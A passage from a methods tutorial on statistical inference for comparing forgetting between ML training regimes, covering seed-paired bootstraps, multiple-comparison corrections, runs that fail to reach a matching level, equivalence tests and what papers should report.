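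A bootstrap of the matched difference should likewise resample whole runs, keeping each run's checkpoints together. It is a good choice with many runs, especially if the readings are far from normally distributed, but with three runs the interval only extends from the lowest difference to the highest, here from 0.4 to 2.6.

Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, shows how misleading a bootstrap interval from a few seeds can be. Du trained image and text classifiers with and without small changes to the training recipe, using three shared seeds. A corrected bootstrap gave intervals that excluded zero in five of six comparisons, but the sign-flip test gave p-values of about 0.25 in all five. Du therefore claims an improvement only when both methods agree, which is impossible with three seeds. Du also compared each baseline with an identical copy, but both used the same seed, so the difference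 was exactly zero and the check doesn't measure how often the bootstrap finds a difference that isn't there.

Comparing each of three runs of A with each of three runs of B gives nine differences, but the data still come from only six runs. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) had 45 pairs from 10 runs and resampled the runs, because the spread among the pairs understated the uncertainty. Resampling questions as well as runs accounts for the sampling error from both, but it needs enough of each. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (2026) did this with three seeds and eight tasks, obtained an interval from 0.13 to 0.71, and did not rely on it.

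### Several matching levels

If a separate 95% interval is computed at each of several performance levels, the chance that at least one misses the true difference is more than 5%. The simplest correction divides the 5% among the levels. For three levels and three pairs of runs, the multiplier rises from 4.30 to 7.65, and the interval at 70% task performance widens to between −3.7 and 6.4 points. With eight pairs, the multiplier rises only from 2.36 to about 3.13.

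This correction is stricter than necessary because readings at neighbouring levels share checkpoints, so their errors tend to be correlated. With many runs, a researcher can instead resample the runs, record the largest standardised error at any level in each resample, and use the 95th percentile of those errors as the multiplier. This gives a band that covers the whole curve at once. *Cluster-Robust Bootstrap Inference in Quantile Regression Models* (2014) constructs such a band for clustered data, though its theory assumes a large number of clusters.

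Claiming that A forgets less at one or more performance levels requires a correction for multiple comparisons, because each extra level tested is another chance to find a difference. No correction is needed to claim that A forgets less at every level tested, since every interval must then exclude zero.

### Runs that never reach the level

Suppose we add a fourth pair of runs to the three in the table. A has forgotten 5 points when it reaches 70%, but B peaks at 69%, having already forgotten 9. If we drop this pair, the average difference stays at 1.33 points. But if B's forgetting would not have fallen with further progress, it would have forgotten at least 9 points at 70%. The difference for this pair would then be at least 4 points, and the average over all four pairs at least 2.0. Dropping the pair would therefore make B look better because one of its runs failed to reach 70%.

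Dropping only the B run and averaging the rest is worse still, because A's average would then include a seed that B's does not. Medical statisticians have a similar problem with outcomes "truncated by death", such as quality of life a year after treatment for patients who did not survive that long. *Causal Inference* (2017) lists one solution under principal stratification, which is to compare the treatments only among patients who would survive under either. Doctors can't identify these patients because each receives only one treatment, but researchers can train the same seed under both regimes and see which seeds reach the level under both. Comparing those pairs of runs is legitimate, but the result applies only to such seeds.

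It is usually better to lower the matching level until every run reaches it, or to train the failed run for longer. If neither works, the paper can give the lower bound and the number of runs that failed. But a few seeds give a poor estimate of how often a regime fails. *Memory or a Clock?* reports that detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in the share of runs that learn its task would take 93 seeds, whereas 3 are enough to detect a 10-point difference in performance averaged over the whole training curve. When no run of a regime reaches the level, as with SFT at the lower learning rate in *Retaining by Doing*, there is no matched difference to put an interval on.

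### Claims of no difference

The interval from −1.5 to 4.2 points includes zero, but that does not show that A and B forget equally. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend an equivalence test for that claim. The researcher first chooses bounds, −δ and δ, within which a difference would be too small to matter. She then uses two one-sided tests to check whether the data rule out a difference below −δ and a difference above δ. At the 5% level, the data rule out both exactly when the 90% interval lies entirely between the bounds.

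For A and B, the 90% interval runs from −0.6 to 3.3 points. With equivalence bounds of ±1 point, the result is inconclusive, showing neither a significant difference nor equivalence. If the true difference were zero and the standard deviation 1.14 points, about 13 pairs would give an 80% chance of showing equivalence. More variable runs require more pairs. In *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026), a study of LoRA, the differences had a standard deviation of 4.17 points. With seven seeds, its 95% interval extended about 3.9 points either side of the mean, and getting that below 2 points would take roughly twenty seeds.

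Claims that two methods match often rest on weaker evidence. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) concludes that LoRA matches full fine-tuning. On its smaller network, where the LoRA models scored about 0.61, the paired difference over three seeds was −0.001, with a 95% interval of ±0.151. This interval is compatible with a large advantage for either method.

Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B with eight seeds to prefer some answers about financial filings over others, then used an equivalence test to check whether three abilities changed by less than 5 points. The training pairs covered only one of these abilities, writing tool calls. Yuan fixed the ±5-point bounds before the main runs. An ability passed if two 90% intervals for its change fell within the bounds, one based on the variation between seeds and one on resampling the 160 questions, and if at least seven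 of the eight seeds also fell within them individually.

| Ability | Change (points) | Interval over seeds | Interval over questions | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting details from a filing | −0.55 | −2.07 to 0.98 | −1.80 to 0.86 | yes |
| Writing tool calls | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | not shown |
| Sorting requests into categories | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | no |

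Tool calls would have passed a test that accounted only for variation between seeds, because the runs agreed closely. But their losses fell on the same few questions, with 5 of the 160 accounting for 28 of the 45 losses, and another set of questions might contain more like those five. Yuan compares each final model with its starting point, but the same test works for matched differences between two regimes.

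Authors need a reason for their choice of bounds, and Tomek and colleagues want them to state it prominently. For side effects, the bound could be the largest loss a developer would accept in exchange for the cheaper regime. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, also advises setting the bounds in advance, since anyone who has seen the interval can choose bounds just outside it.

### What to report

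A reader can redo a matched comparison if the paper gives:

- the step, task score and side effect of every checkpoint in every run, including failed runs
- the number of test questions, and preferably which ones each checkpoint answered correctly
- the matching levels, when the researcher chose them, and the rule for reading between checkpoints
- each run's reading at each level, labelled by seed, and what the seed controls
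- how the analysis treated runs that missed a level
- the method behind each interval, what it resampled if it was a bootstrap, and any correction for several levels
- the bounds for any claim of equivalence, and the reason for them

The paper should also define its "±". The three differences in the example could appear as 1.33 ± 1.14 (the standard deviation), 1.33 ± 0.66 (the standard error) or 1.33 ± 2.83 (the 95% interval). In *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026), the symbol usually means a standard deviation over three seeds, while in the LoRA study of vision transformers it means a 95% interval. The first paper defines the symbol and adds a table of paired differences with their intervals. It also explains that each seed fixes the starting weights and the data order, which a reader needs to know to judge whether pairing makes sense.

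Sharing checkpoints lets others measure side effects that the original researchers didn't consider. Yuan released the code, training pairs, test questions, scoring program and all 40 adapters, five from each of the eight runs. Yuan did not record which version of the compression library the training used. The version could matter, since the measure of training progress was 2.4 times as high on the compressed model as on the uncompressed one.
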